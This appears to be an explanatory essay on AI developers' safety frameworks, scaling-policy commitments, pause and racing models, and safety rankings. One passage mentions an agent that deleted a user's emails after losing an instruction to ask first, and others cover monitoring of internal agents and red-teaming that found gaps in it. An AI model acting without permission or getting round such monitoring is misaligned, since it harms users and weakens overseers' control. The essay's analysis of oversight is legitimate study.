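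Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a strict version of the rule, a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of December, separates the company's own plans from stronger recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

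Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, but weakened its promises about more capable models. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. It also no longer promises that, once its models can do the work of a junior researcher, it will make a full case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

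Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old rule was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also appreciates the honesty but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals instead, though it sets the goals and largely judges its own progress.

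OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make exceptions for competition. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the frameworks that the other two published in 2025.

| Company and version | What has to come first | How competitors affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existing protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic will adopt the stronger industry-wide safeguards if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so |
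| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and already during development if capability is "Critical" | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A review of the evidence for safety before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability, and before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research | Google DeepMind's adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

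OpenAI proposed a stricter order for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework and described a full safety case as a goal.

A single check before release may not be enough for AI systems that keep changing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, which continually produce new behaviour. They also show why this work is difficult to finish in advance: an agent can be acceptably safe in everything observers have seen so far and still exceed the acceptable risk later. One agent deleted emails from a user's inbox after losing an earlier instruction to ask before acting. A developer would have to repeat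 the safety checks for as long as such an agent runs.

### Noticing a threshold in time

A company can follow its own rule only if it notices that it is approaching a threshold. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared it had met this threshold on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, it had acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

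The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include recording and analysing all critical AI development work and systematically testing its models' alignment. It completed one planned measure on October 6, about a month before its declaration. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes this measure as an automated search for ways past the company's filters, meant to do at least as well as all the outside testers it pays to find them. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, even this measure came late.

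OpenAI extended one safeguard, the monitoring of its internal AI agents, after it already had the capability the safeguard was meant to control. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing this monitoring as it stood on July 21, 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs had no such monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by late October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system combines probes of the models' internal activity with AI reviewers, automated investigations and human responders.

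OpenAI held back some large training runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted one of these runs on August 28, after the requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed paused. OpenAI therefore put new safeguards first for at least that run, although it had previously trained capable models without the monitoring. These dates don't show whether monitoring works less well when it is added late, or how much capability OpenAI gave up by waiting.

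### A model of early and late safety work

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare early and late safety work. In the model, a leading developer's computing power doubles every six months, and the developer divides it among capability research, safety research and customers. The developer starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and takes 18 months to get from the first AI to the last.

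The first equation gives the speed of progress:

speed of capability growth = research productivity of the current model × √(computing power for capability research)

Four times as much computing power doubles the speed. Research productivity also rises tenfold over the period, because better AI models help with the research.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

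When safety gets its usual 5% of the computing power, the developer gains 0.086 units a month. Giving safety all the computing power, 20 times as much, multiplies the monthly gain by only about 2.7, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns to it.

That knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which people might irreversibly lose control of AI:

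hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A month of safety research at the usual share therefore removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the probability of a catastrophe:

probability = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

At full speed, the total hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability. About three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

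If the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months and gives the freed computing power to safety, its safety knowledge grows by about 0.186 a month, or 2.23 over the year. This cuts all later hazard to about 11% of its previous level, so total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.15. The year of waiting adds only about 0.01, because the first model is not very dangerous. The probability of catastrophe is then about 15%.

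A pause helps less later on, because by then the current model is more dangerous to keep running and less development remains for the new knowledge to make safer. If computing power is divided the same way, pausing for an extra month after month 16.7 increases the risk.

Starting late can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and some of the earlier knowledge stops applying. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause:

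| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In the first three rows, starting immediately is the best option or close to it. Waiting noticeably helps only when both conditions hold, and then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points.

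In the first row, the developer ends up with the same capability and the same safety knowledge no matter when it pauses. Early safety work is better only because it protects more of the development, much as the hypothetical factory saved more in the meantime by improving quality first. This result is not evidence that early safety work makes the final AI safer.

### Limiting both danger and delay

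Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to keep development from running more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, running the final model would by itself create 57 times the permitted hazard. Bringing the hazard down to the cap takes 4.05 units of safety knowledge, because e^4.05 is about 57. The developer can gain only about 0.236 units a month even if it devotes all its computing power to safety, so it needs at least 17.2 months.

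The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the developer may be able to keep the promise. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer would need more than 30 months even without doing any capability research, and could not keep both promises.

Growing computing power makes it fairly efficient for a developer to spend the first year only on safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original capability research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and spend the rest on safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

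Slowing capability research does not reduce risk by itself. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power throughout would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, whose proposals Gan uses as a starting point. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Rescaling the risk to match those medians would not change the best start dates in the table, but different assumptions about how safety research works could.

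Gan's model also can't show whether safety and capability compete, because it assumes they do. Any computing power used for safety is unavailable for something else, and the comparison of early and late pauses leaves out any benefit that safety research might have for capability. If safety work also made AI systems more useful, a developer would lose less by doing it early than the model implies.

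### Racing against other companies

The developer in that model faces a deadline in place of active competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In their model, each team has a certain ability and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score, ability minus care, builds the AI first. Its level of care is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

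For example, a team with ability 0.9 and care 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a less able team with ability 0.7 and care 0.5, which scores 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know more about one another's abilities.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the compute model to three competing companies. Each keeps its safety research at 5% of computing power and chooses how much to devote to capability research. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but the company accounts for only part of the danger it adds for everyone. The companies finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same capability research share for all three to maximise their joint benefit, they would finish in 69 months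 with a 4.1% risk.

One company achieves much less by slowing down alone, because its competitors only partly slow down in response. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety also helps less than the common rule, lowering the risk only to 53.6% if they keep racing. Gan makes the same distinction about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, the audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race.

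Gan assumed an 18-month race and adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced that race. The model therefore shows what would happen if competition were that strong, but Gan did not measure how strongly real companies respond to the prize.

Competition helps explain the exceptions in the safety frameworks. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to delay a costly safeguard until its competitors adopt it. But if every company waits, none will adopt the safeguard, even if each would prefer that they all did.

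### Do the most capable companies have the best safeguards?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its preparations against existential risk. The top three also made some of the world's most capable models.

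If those three were also the three most capable companies, chance would be unlikely to explain the match, because only one of the 56 possible groups of three would fit. But that would not show that safety work had made them more capable, or that greater capability had led to more safety work. They have more money and staff than most of the others, and these resources can support both safety and capability, as in the comparisons of safety scores across models. Three of the five lower-ranked companies are Chinese, so differences in regulation and reporting may also matter.

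Eight companies are too few for researchers to adjust for all these differences, which was difficult even in the Oregon study of workplace safety, with its more than 100,000 organisations. The index also gives credit for published policies and test results, which may reflect how open a company is more than how safe its models are.

The grades also depend on what the institute chooses to measure. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute criticised Anthropic, one of its two top-graded companies, for racing towards AI that can build itself. A company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still bring a dangerous capability closer.

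### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic's argument against pausing while other companies continue assumes that a company has to stay near the frontier of AI development to do useful safety research. Its chief executive adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. In this view, a careful company that leaves the race gives up influence over how the remaining companies develop AI.

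OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Researchers with only older models might not have found these problems. This shows that researchers need access to advanced models, but it doesn't show that a company has to release them quickly or build them before its competitors do.

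Critics reply that developers who act on this argument speed up the race they mean to make safer. Every developer can claim to be more responsible than its competitors, and each new model one of them builds puts pressure on the others. Gan's racing model supports this concern, because adding companies to it gives each one more reason to hurry. A careful newcomer that makes the others race harder reduces the overall danger only if its safety research removes more risk than the extra speed adds.

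The two positions partly depend on how much safety research on today's models will help with later ones. In Gan's model of early and late safety work, a company should delay a pause substantially only if both stronger models make the research much more productive and earlier knowledge loses much of its value. Researchers could measure that loss by developing a safety method on one generation of models and testing how well it works on the next.

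AI companies could test whether safety research requires building frontier models by giving outside researchers access to theirs. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring even though neither organisation builds frontier models. If outsiders with such access regularly made discoveries like this, a company would have less reason to start building frontier models for the sake of safety research. But outside researchers would still depend on the leading developers for access.
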